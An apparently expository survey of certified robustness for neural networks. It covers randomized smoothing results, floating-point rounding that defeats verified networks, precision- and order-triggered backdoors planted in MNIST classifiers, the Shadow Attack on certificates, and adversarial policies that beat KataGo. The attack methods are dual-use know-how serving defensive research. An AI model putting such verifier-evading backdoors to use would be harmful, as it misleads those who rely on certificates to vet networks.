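Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, so the radius is about σ when the network classifies 84% of noisy copies as A.

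This follows from considering the base network that a given change δ would affect most. The network must answer A on a region that contains a share p of the noise around x. The worst such region contains as little as possible of the noise around x + δ, so it consists of the points that are least likely under the noise around x + δ relative to the noise around x. If both noise distributions are normal with the same width, the ratio of these likelihoods depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

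The problem now has one dimension. If the region holds a share p of the noise around x, its boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Class A keeps its majority as long as the centre of the noise has not crossed the boundary, so it keeps it whenever δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p). The noise is the same in every direction, so the direction of δ doesn't matter. The argument doesn't depend on how an attacker finds δ, so it covers every attack within the radius.

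A more general version also uses an upper bound p_B on the probability of the runner-up class, and gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Setting p_B to 1 − p turns it into the simpler formula.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be certified from p alone, because the worst-case network above changes its answer just outside this one. A particular network may still be much more robust than its certificate shows, so a small certified radius is not evidence of a nearby adversarial example. For instance, they construct a network for which g gives the same answer everywhere, yet the theorem certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

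### Certifying one image

For a neural network, p has to be estimated by sampling. The procedure for one image is:

1. Run f on a few noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most common label as the candidate A.
2. Run f on many fresh copies, usually 100,000, and count how often it returns A.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p from that count. The bound may exceed the true probability with a chance of at most α, usually 0.001.
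4. If p is below one half, abstain. Otherwise, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p).

The second sample has to be fresh because a label chosen for appearing often in a sample tends to look more probable in that sample than it really is.

Take σ = 0.25, 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, and suppose f returns A on every copy. If the true probability of A were p, the chance of this happening would be p¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.001 gives p = 0.9993. Then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 3.20 and the radius is about 0.80. Less agreement gives smaller radii:

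| Copies labelled A | Lower bound p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 |
| 9,900 | 0.987 | 0.55 |
| 6,000 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| 5,100 | 0.49 | none (abstain) |

The first row shows the most that 10,000 copies can certify, which is 0.80. This limit applies even if f returns A for every possible picture, so that no change of any size could alter the answer. Ten times as many copies raise the limit only to 0.95, and a hundred times as many to 1.09. A larger σ raises it faster but makes the pictures harder to classify.

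### The results of 2019

Cohen and colleagues trained their base networks on noisy pictures, because a network trained only on clean ones does badly under noise. Their CIFAR-10 results, from a 110-layer network and 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, show the trade-off. Each entry is the certified accuracy at that ℓ2 radius, and radius 0 gives the ordinary accuracy of g.

| σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
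|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros come from the sampling ceiling, which is about 3.8σ at 100,000 copies, and don't measure how robust the classifiers are beyond it.

On ImageNet, with a 50-layer network, certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The classifiers used at those radii had ordinary accuracies of 67%, 57% and 44%. Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one pixel value by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 photographs, so each figure has a sampling error of about two percentage points. But no other certified defence had been shown to work on full-size ImageNet photographs.

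Smoothing also did well where deterministic methods were practical. Using the same small network as a convex-relaxation method by Wong and colleagues, it certified more CIFAR-10 pictures at all but the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues attributed this to the convex-relaxation method's training, which often drove many of the network's filters to zero, much as IBP training leaves most units inactive. Smoothing does not require its base network to be constrained in this way.

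### Better base networks

The theorem works for any f, so a developer can improve the certificates simply by finding a base network that classifies noisy pictures more reliably. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, did this with adversarial training. Ordinary PGD training of the base network was not enough, so they attacked the smoothed classifier instead. With F_y for the probability that the base network gives the correct label, their attack looks for the x′ that maximizes

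−log E[F_y(x′ + η)].

Cohen and colleagues had tried the similar-looking E[−log F_y(x′ + η)], which averages the loss instead of the probability, and found it ineffective. Suppose there are only two noise draws, and the network gives the correct label probabilities of 0.45 and 0.45 at one point, and 0.99 and 0.01 at another. The average loss is much higher at the second point (2.3 against 0.8) because −log 0.01 is so large. But the average probability is lower at the first point (0.45 against 0.50), and a lower average probability is what weakens the smoothed classifier.

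Training on these attacks, with noise added to the altered pictures, raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0. The new networks' certified accuracy was higher than the 2019 networks' accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the same radius, while accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound, so no stronger attack could reverse the ranking.

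Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, trained nothing. They put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treated the pair as f. The denoiser was a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise of many different strengths. They matched its noise setting to σ and ran it once per copy. Running it in many small steps, as one does to generate pictures, produced sharper images but invented details, and the classifier then made more mistakes. These are the best ImageNet results of each method:

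| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Salman and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 56% | 71.1% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 37% | 38.1% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 28% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 20% | 13.1% |

At radius 1.0 the denoiser reached 54.3% certified accuracy, compared with 44.6% for the best earlier method. Ordinary accuracy also improved, to 82.8% for the classifier used at radius 0.5. The advantage disappears at large radii, which require heavy noise. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the denoiser then fills in features of the wrong class.

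Some of the gain comes from data. The ImageNet classifier had been pretrained on a larger collection of pictures, while the earlier methods in the table had not. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone certified 55.7%, below the 58% from Salman and colleagues, although tuning it on denoised pictures raised this to 63.8%. At radius 0.25, Carlini and colleagues list the best denoised classifier's 79.3% as the highest figure, but Salman and colleagues had already reported 81% with extra data. The comparison left that result out, probably because it covered only noise levels of 0.25 and above, and Salman and colleagues had also used 0.12.

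A denoised picture still differs from the original, and more so as σ grows. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) therefore train the classifier to cope with these errors. They use a search like PGD to find the noise whose denoised picture most confuses the classifier, then train on the result. They report the best certified accuracy so far against ℓ2 changes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

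### How the guarantee differs from a deterministic proof

Unlike a sound verifier, smoothing may certify a false property, with a chance of up to 0.1% per picture. Over 10,000 test pictures, that allows at most about ten false certificates on average. The effect on the headline figures is small. Cohen and colleagues give a formula that corrects for it, and after the correction their 49% at radius 0.5 becomes at least 48% of the same photographs, with 99.9% confidence. The possibility of false certificates does make refutation harder, though, because a single counterexample inside a certified radius could be an error that the method allows for.

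The certificate also applies only to g, so someone who certifies a network by smoothing and then runs the base network f on its own has no guarantee. In practice, g can only be approximated, because computing its exact vote would take infinitely many noisy copies. The system instead draws a finite sample and abstains if the vote is too close. The ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.25 abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by altering the picture, within the certified radius, so that A wins only just over half the votes. The exact g still returns A, but the system will often abstain. The certificate therefore rules out a wrong label, up to the chance of error, but does not prevent the system from abstaining.

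The sampling is slow. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on one graphics processor, though a prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds and was right 65% of the time. Larger base networks take longer. The denoiser and classifier that Carlini and colleagues used took 1.5 seconds per picture, and at that rate 10,000 noisy copies would take about four hours. The copies are independent, so many processors can share the work, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position*. But a certificate still usually needs tens or hundreds of thousands of copies, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025).

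### Changes measured by the largest pixel

Gaussian noise gives a guarantee in the ℓ2 norm, while most of the figures for adversarial training use ℓ∞. The simplest way to convert between them is to use an ℓ2 ball that contains the ℓ∞ ball. If each of d pixel values can change by up to ε, the ℓ2 length of the change can be as large as ε√d, so the certified ℓ2 radius must be at least ε√d.

For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of pictures this way, with 86.2% ordinary accuracy. Both figures are higher than those of AD-CERT, a deterministic method that certified 65.08% at the same radius, but Salman and colleagues chose the best of all their networks, including those trained with extra data. At 8/255, the required ℓ2 radius is 1.74, and their best network certified about 25% at 1.75, compared with 35.84% for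 AD-CERT and 40.39% for SortNet.

For a 224 × 224 photograph, √d is about 388, so certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. The best methods that Carlini and colleagues list certify less than a quarter of photographs even at an ℓ2 radius of 3. Cohen and colleagues point out that a large picture remains recognisable under heavier noise than a small one. Higher resolution therefore allows a larger σ and somewhat larger ℓ2 radii, but no published certificate comes near 12.

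### Scale, and a deterministic rival

Smoothing's main advantage is that f can be any classifier. The ImageNet system of 2022 combined a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million, and the proof used only their outputs. When Cohen and colleagues wrote their paper, exact verifiers had not handled networks larger than about 100,000 units, and those networks had to be trained in ways that limited what they could represent.

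Smoothing is no longer the only certified method that works on ImageNet, as it was for several years. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks of up to two billion parameters whose outputs can never change by more than their inputs do, measured in ℓ2. The layers use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing the distances between them. If a two-class network of this kind gives a score 0.7 above the decision threshold, no change to the input with an ℓ2 length below 0.7 can reverse the decision. A single run of the network gives the certificate, without added noise or any chance of sampling error.

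The largest LipNeXt network certifies 22.4% of ImageNet photographs at radius 1.0, up from 14.2% for an earlier network of the same kind, and LipNeXt's accuracy was still rising with size. Four years earlier, smoothing with a denoiser had certified 54.3% at that radius, with an ordinary accuracy of 77.1% compared with LipNeXt's 41.0%. The gap is narrower on CIFAR-10, where LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at radius 0.42 with extra synthetic data, and the best denoised classifier certified 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5.

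## Verified networks that still failed

A verifier usually proves a statement about a network that computes with exact real numbers. The program that classifies pictures rounds its numbers, so it can fail on inputs that the proof covers. A proof that holds for the program can still mislead, because the specification may leave out changes that matter or require the same answer for pictures that people would label differently.

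### Rounding errors in verified networks

Most neural networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. Above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) it cannot represent odd numbers, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴. Such rounding errors are usually tiny compared with the numbers involved. But a complete verifier certifies a network as robust even when its smallest margin is barely above zero, and a rounding error larger than that margin can change the label.

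Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this into an attack. They trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with PGD and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes the problem to the optimiser Gurobi. They then took 32 images from each dataset that MIPVerify had declared robust, and treated each one as follows:

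1. Darken the image until MIPVerify only just declares it robust. Darkening it by a further ten-millionth of its original brightness would reverse the verdict.
2. Use the verifier to find the point in the ball around the darkened image where the margin is smallest.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 to patches of that picture, without leaving the ball, and keep those that lower the margin the program computes. Stop when the label changes.

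The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which covered five ways of computing a convolution (the sliding-filter step of an image network) in the PyTorch software library. Success depended heavily on the implementation. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded for 25 of the 32 images with the Winograd algorithm, which is fast but rounds less accurately, and for only 6 with another method on the same graphics processor.

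This failure rate is far higher than it would be for ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard had darkened each picture until the verifier could only just prove it robust. CROWN, an incomplete verifier with looser bounds, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, so it produced no false proofs that this attack could expose. To get a false proof from CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to design the network themselves. They chose one unit's bias so that, in exact arithmetic, the unit's input could reach zero but never exceed it. CROWN proved that the unit always stays off, but when the network ran, rounding pushed the input above zero and changed the label in all five implementations.

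Jia and Rinard reject the use of a safety margin, such as verifying at ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999, because the size of the numerical error depends on the network, and whoever supplies the weights can enlarge it. They suggest rounding the verifier's bounds outwards and stating which implementations the result covers. Another option is to quantise the network, restricting its values to steps so coarse that rounding can remove any numerical error.

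### The same network on different machines

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output of exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program could give. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding is theoretically sound, but it may not be practically sound because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order in which the numbers are added.

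Suppose a unit adds 1, 1, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. Adding from left to right gives the correct answer, 2. If 2²⁴ is moved to the front, rounding removes each 1 and the result is 0. A verifier that adds in the first order never rounds, so it computes a range from 2 to 2. That range contains the exact answer but not the 0 that a machine using the second order may return. A verifier that used the second order and rounded outwards would get a range from 0 to 4, which contains both results.

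Parallel hardware may add the numbers in an order that isn't fixed in advance, so a practically sound verifier would have to allow for every possible order. Szász and colleagues prove that some obvious shortcuts, such as checking only the order from largest to smallest, can miss the lowest result. They suspect that finding the order that gives the lowest or highest result is NP-hard.

They added backdoors to an MNIST classifier trained for robustness at ε = 0.1, so that it gives wrong labels when a sum like this one comes out a certain way. One such network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, called Order1, has a backdoor that depends on the order of addition. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, it scored 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

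Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers on the networks, with 100 test images each. A verifier passed if it declared none of the images robust.

| Verifier | Precision switch | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | misled | passed | misled | misled |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | misled | passed | passed | misled |

All eight verifiers passed on Order1, because its sum forces interval arithmetic to round even when the terms are added in the usual order. Order2 and Order3 are harder. Szász and colleagues attribute the four passes on Order2 to luck, since those verifiers may have used wider intervals or a different order of addition.

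The evidence on Order3 is weaker than the table suggests. Its backdoor never activated in any of the eight environments tested, so the verifiers missed a possible failure that nobody has observed. The precision switch did activate, but its designers set it to respond to a precision different from the verifier's, and the verifiers were not given the deployed network's precision. Szász and colleagues accept that practically sound verification will need strong assumptions about the deployment environment. If the order, precision and rounding are all fixed and known, a verifier that follows them exactly can be sound.

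### Proofs that allow for rounding

All of these networks contain deliberate sabotage. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also tested ordinary ones. The tests used a certifier that computes with exact fractions and whose code comes with a formal proof of correctness, so the only rounding was in the network. The certifier relies on a Lipschitz constant K, an upper limit on how fast the margin can change as the input moves. It certifies an image at ℓ2 radius ε if

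margin > K · ε.

On ordinary networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the standard radii, such as 0.3 for MNIST, a PGD search found none.

Murray then sabotaged the MNIST network by adding 1,000,000 to every unit of its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect at the output. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, and the certificates stay the same, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers made the rounding errors about a million times bigger. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000. For 24 of those, the search found an image within the certified radius that the running network labelled differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%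 of the certified images). The danger is therefore greatest for someone who relies on a certificate to vet a network from an untrusted source.

Murray's solution is to compute a separate bound r on the effect of rounding anywhere in the ball, and to certify only if

margin > K · ε + r.

This check certified nothing on the sabotaged networks. On the ordinary MNIST network, certified accuracy fell only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, though measurements from a 64-bit run tightened the bound and raised certified accuracy to 27.52%. In 16-bit arithmetic the check certified nothing. It also assumes standard rounding and doesn't cover specialised hardware routines, so part of the problem that Szász and colleagues raised remains open. Murray says that most leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, still assume exact arithmetic.

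An alternative is to verify the program's source code, including its rounding. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known correct answers. One example is SoftSign, which divides x by |x| + 1. Mathematically it never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it drops from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the cases and a wrong one on 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

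### Counterexamples in the 2026 competition

Rounding also makes it hard to judge whether a failure reported by a verifier is real. Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the property being checked. If the only failures lie just outside the permitted inputs, one verifier can correctly prove the original property while another submits a counterexample that the competition accepts.

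In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. They ran each submitted input through the network with a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software on an ordinary processor, then sorted the results:

- If the output broke the property exactly, the counterexample counted as correct, and any verifier that had claimed a proof lost points.
- If the output broke it only when allowed a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier still received full points, but the result could not count against a claimed proof.

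Suppose a counterexample to robustness needs "dog" to score at least as high as "cat", but in the organisers' run "dog" falls short by 0.00005. The verifier that submitted it may have found a real failure that disappeared in rounding, or a rival that reported a proof of robustness may be right, so neither loses points.

The organisers say this is a compromise. Their reference run also uses rounded arithmetic, so a borderline counterexample might pass on their machine and fail on another. Specifying the software makes the scoring repeatable, but it doesn't define a valid counterexample for every implementation. For future competitions they propose stricter tests of soundness and, in the longer term, requiring verifiers to produce proofs that others can check. Such proofs would expose bugs in a verifier, but a proof that assumes exact arithmetic would still not account for rounding in the deployed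 network.

### Digits that change while the answer stays the same

A robustness specification requires a network to give every picture in the ball the same label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that some of those pictures can deserve different labels. They studied a digit classifier that another team had proved at least 87% accurate on MNIST when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, but a change of that size can turn some digits into others.

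Tramèr and colleagues tried to change which digit people saw without changing the classifier's answer, the reverse of an ordinary attack. Their automated method searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it as a guide for altering the original within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

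At ε = 0.4, the automated method succeeded on 37% of its pictures and the manual one on 88%. The certified classifier kept the original label on 96% of the automated pictures, as expected from its proof. It agreed with people's labels on 63% of the automated pictures and only 12% of the manual ones. Tramèr and colleagues call the proof "mathematically correct", but it guaranteed that the classifier would still answer "3" after the picture had become a 5.

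Robust training seems to make this worse. An undefended network gave the new label for 33% of the automatically generated pictures at ε = 0.3 that people relabelled, while a network trained with PGD at that radius never did. There were only about 20 such pictures, so the exact rates are uncertain. But when Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at increasing radii, the networks matched people's labels less often as the radius grew.

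A smaller radius only partly avoids the problem. In one ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, a change of ℓ2 length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length leaves the bird easy to recognise. A specification with a radius of 20 would require the classifier to keep labelling the pineapple a goldfinch, and one with a radius of 18 would allow it to fail on the noise. No simple distance avoids this dilemma completely. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that always matched human judgement would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because it could be used to label any picture by finding the nearest labelled example.

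A certificate is more likely to cover pictures whose true label has changed when its radius is large. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people. The usual radius of 8/255 is about a third of that, so certificates at that radius are much less likely to cover such pictures. The problem is greater for MNIST, where classifiers can be made robust at very large radii.

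### Rotations, recolouring and other changes

The opposite mistake is to leave out changes that people would ignore. If a white digit on a black background moves one pixel to the left, some pixels along its edges change from black to white. That is a change of 1.0, which puts the shifted picture far outside even the ball of radius 0.4, so a certificate for the ball does not cover it. Cullen and colleagues point out that certificates based on ℓp norms are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

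Changing the colours can have the same effect. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, describe an earlier attack that keeps each pixel's brightness fixed and looks for the smallest change in colour saturation that makes the network fail. The picture still looks natural, but its pixel values may have changed a lot.

A specification can include such changes if someone works out which pixel values they produce. MetaRoom, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, does this for a camera moving around a room. Its creators calculated the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes as the camera moves, and the verifier checks every picture within those ranges. The movements, for example a rotation of 0.00025 degrees or a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre, are much smaller than those a robot's camera makes in ordinary use.

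### Wrong answers with valid certificates

Ghiasi and colleagues went further and looked for pictures that a certified classifier labels wrongly and also certifies. Their Shadow Attack doesn't limit the size of the change δ. It chooses a wrong label and searches for the δ that minimises

loss towards the wrong label + λ₁·C(δ) + λ₂·TV(δ) + λ₃·D(δ).

C penalises changes in the overall colour, TV penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and D penalises changing the red, green and blue values by different amounts. The weights λ set how much each penalty counts. The result tends to be a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas that people hardly notice, although its ℓ2 length is large. Against randomised smoothing, the attack averages the loss over 400 noisy copies of the image, so that the network gives nearly all of them the wrong label.

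A version of the attack succeeded on every validation picture for which the smoothed classifier gave an answer. Ghiasi and colleagues compared the average certified radii of these false pictures with those of ordinary ones:

| Data | Noise σ | Ordinary pictures | Shadow Attack pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
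| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

They write that the false pictures have larger radii on average, which is true for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. On ImageNet, they tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

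The attack also worked against CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP. At ε = 8/255, about 33% of the attack images received a wrong label and a certificate, while 28–29% of ordinary images received the right label and a certificate. For the attack at ε = 2/255, the paper's text gives a rate of roughly 15%, but its table implies 46–50%.

These certificates are all true. Each guarantees that every picture within a certain distance of the altered picture gets the same label. The classifier gives the original a different, correct label, so the original must lie outside that distance. Ghiasi and colleagues accept that their attack "does not invalidate the certificates". They warn against taking a certificate as a sign that the label is right.

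### What a certificate says about an unknown picture

Cullen and colleagues made this into a general argument in 2025. They argue that a certificate is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest picture with a different label, although papers often describe it as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The two descriptions agree if the picture is clean and its label is right, but if the picture is already adversarial, the nearest picture with a different label may be one the network labels correctly. They conclude that a certificate cannot show whether someone has attacked the picture or whether the label is correct.

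One example is a classifier that ignores its input and gives one fixed label with probability 0.75. Smoothing certifies every picture at a radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.67σ. The certificates are true because no change to the input can alter the answer, but they are useless.

The argument is correct about a single picture whose true label is unknown. It does not undermine certified accuracy, the usual measure of certified defences, because that measure counts a picture only if the network labels it correctly. On a test set with ten equally common classes, the constant classifier would have a certified accuracy of 10%. Researchers offered certificates as guarantees around correctly labelled data, and Cullen and colleagues concede that the usual description of certificates is accurate there. Neither they nor Ghiasi and colleagues report a network changing its label within a certified radius.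 The failures that do contradict certificates come from rounding.

A certificate can also be useful when the true label is unknown, provided that the threat model holds. Suppose an attacker can change a picture by at most ε, and the system certifies the picture it receives at a radius larger than ε. The original lies within that radius, so the classifier would have given it the same label. The answer can therefore be wrong only if the classifier would also have been wrong about the original. This reasoning does not apply to the Shadow Attack, which makes changes larger than ε.

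Cullen and colleagues suggest that the only reliable information a user can act on is the absence of a certificate. That absence is weak evidence of an attack, because many clean images also lack certificates. They also warn that certificates help attackers by showing where adversarial examples cannot be, and recommend that only trusted users see the certificates. This would hinder an outsider who can only query the system, but anyone who has the network can compute the certificates themselves.

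Their remaining objection is that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other defences, so partial protection may not be better than none. This is plausible, but they support it mainly by comparison with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about personal data that critics have warned companies may use as advertising. They ask researchers to present each certificate with its threat model, its radius and the kind of data it covers.

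## A Go program trained against its known weakness

Unlike image classifiers and collision-avoidance networks, programs that play the board game Go have no specifications that a verifier can check, so researchers test their robustness by training opponents to beat them. The best-studied example is KataGo, a program created by David Wu that plays well above the level of the best humans. In 2022, researchers found that KataGo misjudges one kind of position so badly that a weak player can beat it. KataGo's training has included examples of that kind of position since December 2022.

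In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network predicts the most plausible next moves and each player's chance of winning. The search plays out promising moves, runs the network on the resulting positions and revises the first estimates. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move. With one visit it follows the network alone, and with 4,096 it explores a large tree of possible continuations. KataGo learns by playing against itself and training the network to predict the results of the search.

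### The cyclic attack

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary, a second Go program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. Under their threat model, the adversary can only place stones or pass during a game. During training, it can run KataGo's network on any position, but it cannot read the network's parameters or compute gradients.

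They started from KataGo's own training method and made three changes:

- The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learns only from its own moves. Wang and colleagues call this victim-play.
- When the adversary's search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, it uses KataGo's network to predict the reply.
- The adversary starts with random parameters and faces an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to later versions, and then to versions that search more.

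The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. A new adversary, trained the same way against the patched program, found the cyclic attack.

In this attack, KataGo surrounds a small group of the adversary's stones with a ring of its own stones. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it at once. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A human would capture the small group inside the ring first.

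The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search, and 97% of games against the original at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than any human. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs, so it won by exploiting a specific weakness, not by playing better Go. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

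### Robustness without an ε-ball

A ball around a picture makes sense because a tiny change to the pixels should not change the label. In Go, a single stone can decide whether a large group survives, so positions that differ by one stone may need completely different moves. The correct move is often unknown, because nobody can compute perfect play across Go's roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions. A requirement such as "never lose a won game" would have to hold against every opponent over hundreds of moves.

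The closest equivalent to adversarial risk is exploitability, which measures how much better the best possible opponent does against the program than against perfect play. A trained adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better adversary may exist.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, propose three more practical definitions:

- Human robustness: there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill, taking over from the program, would consistently and intentionally get a much better result. An all-knowing observer picks the moment, but the person gets no hindsight.
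- Training-compute robustness: training an adversary that beats the program takes a lot of computation.
- Inference-compute robustness: the program's win rate against an adversary rises quickly as it searches more.

The second definition can be written as a formula. For a program π and a number p between 0 and 1,

R_p(π) = the least compute that trains an adversary to win at least a share 1 − p of games against π,

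where the adversary may use no more compute per move than π does. Any program wins half its games against a copy of itself, so R₀.₅ is at most the compute that trained it. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so each successful attack gives an upper bound on R_p, just as accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

### Training on cyclic positions

The first defence was to start 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Wu, posting as lightvector in the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, noted that the early improvement came mostly in positions close to the final capture. He expected the learning to spread to earlier positions over successive networks.

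The training worked against the original adversary. According to the research project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 network beat it in 94.1% of games without search and in all 50 test games at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the defended networks, and the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits recovered to 47%.

Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, which had received more than twice as much of this training. The table's last column gives the compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the compute used for KataGo.

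| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Large cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
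| May 2024 | Large cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones where KataGo would normally capture one back. Here recapturing would recreate an earlier board position, which Go's superko rule forbids, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo receives the illegal move as part of its input, so it has the information it needs to avoid the mistake. Wu, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, called this a blind spot only two or three moves deep. The same shape is common and harmless in ordinary games. The network's predictions for these positions did not change when he switched to a different superko rule.

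In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift adversary and the new cyclic adversary to the training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91% to 0%, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary from May 2023 for another 293 GPU-days (days on one Nvidia V100 processor). It learned to use a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. The network it beat had taken about 41,500 GPU-days to train.

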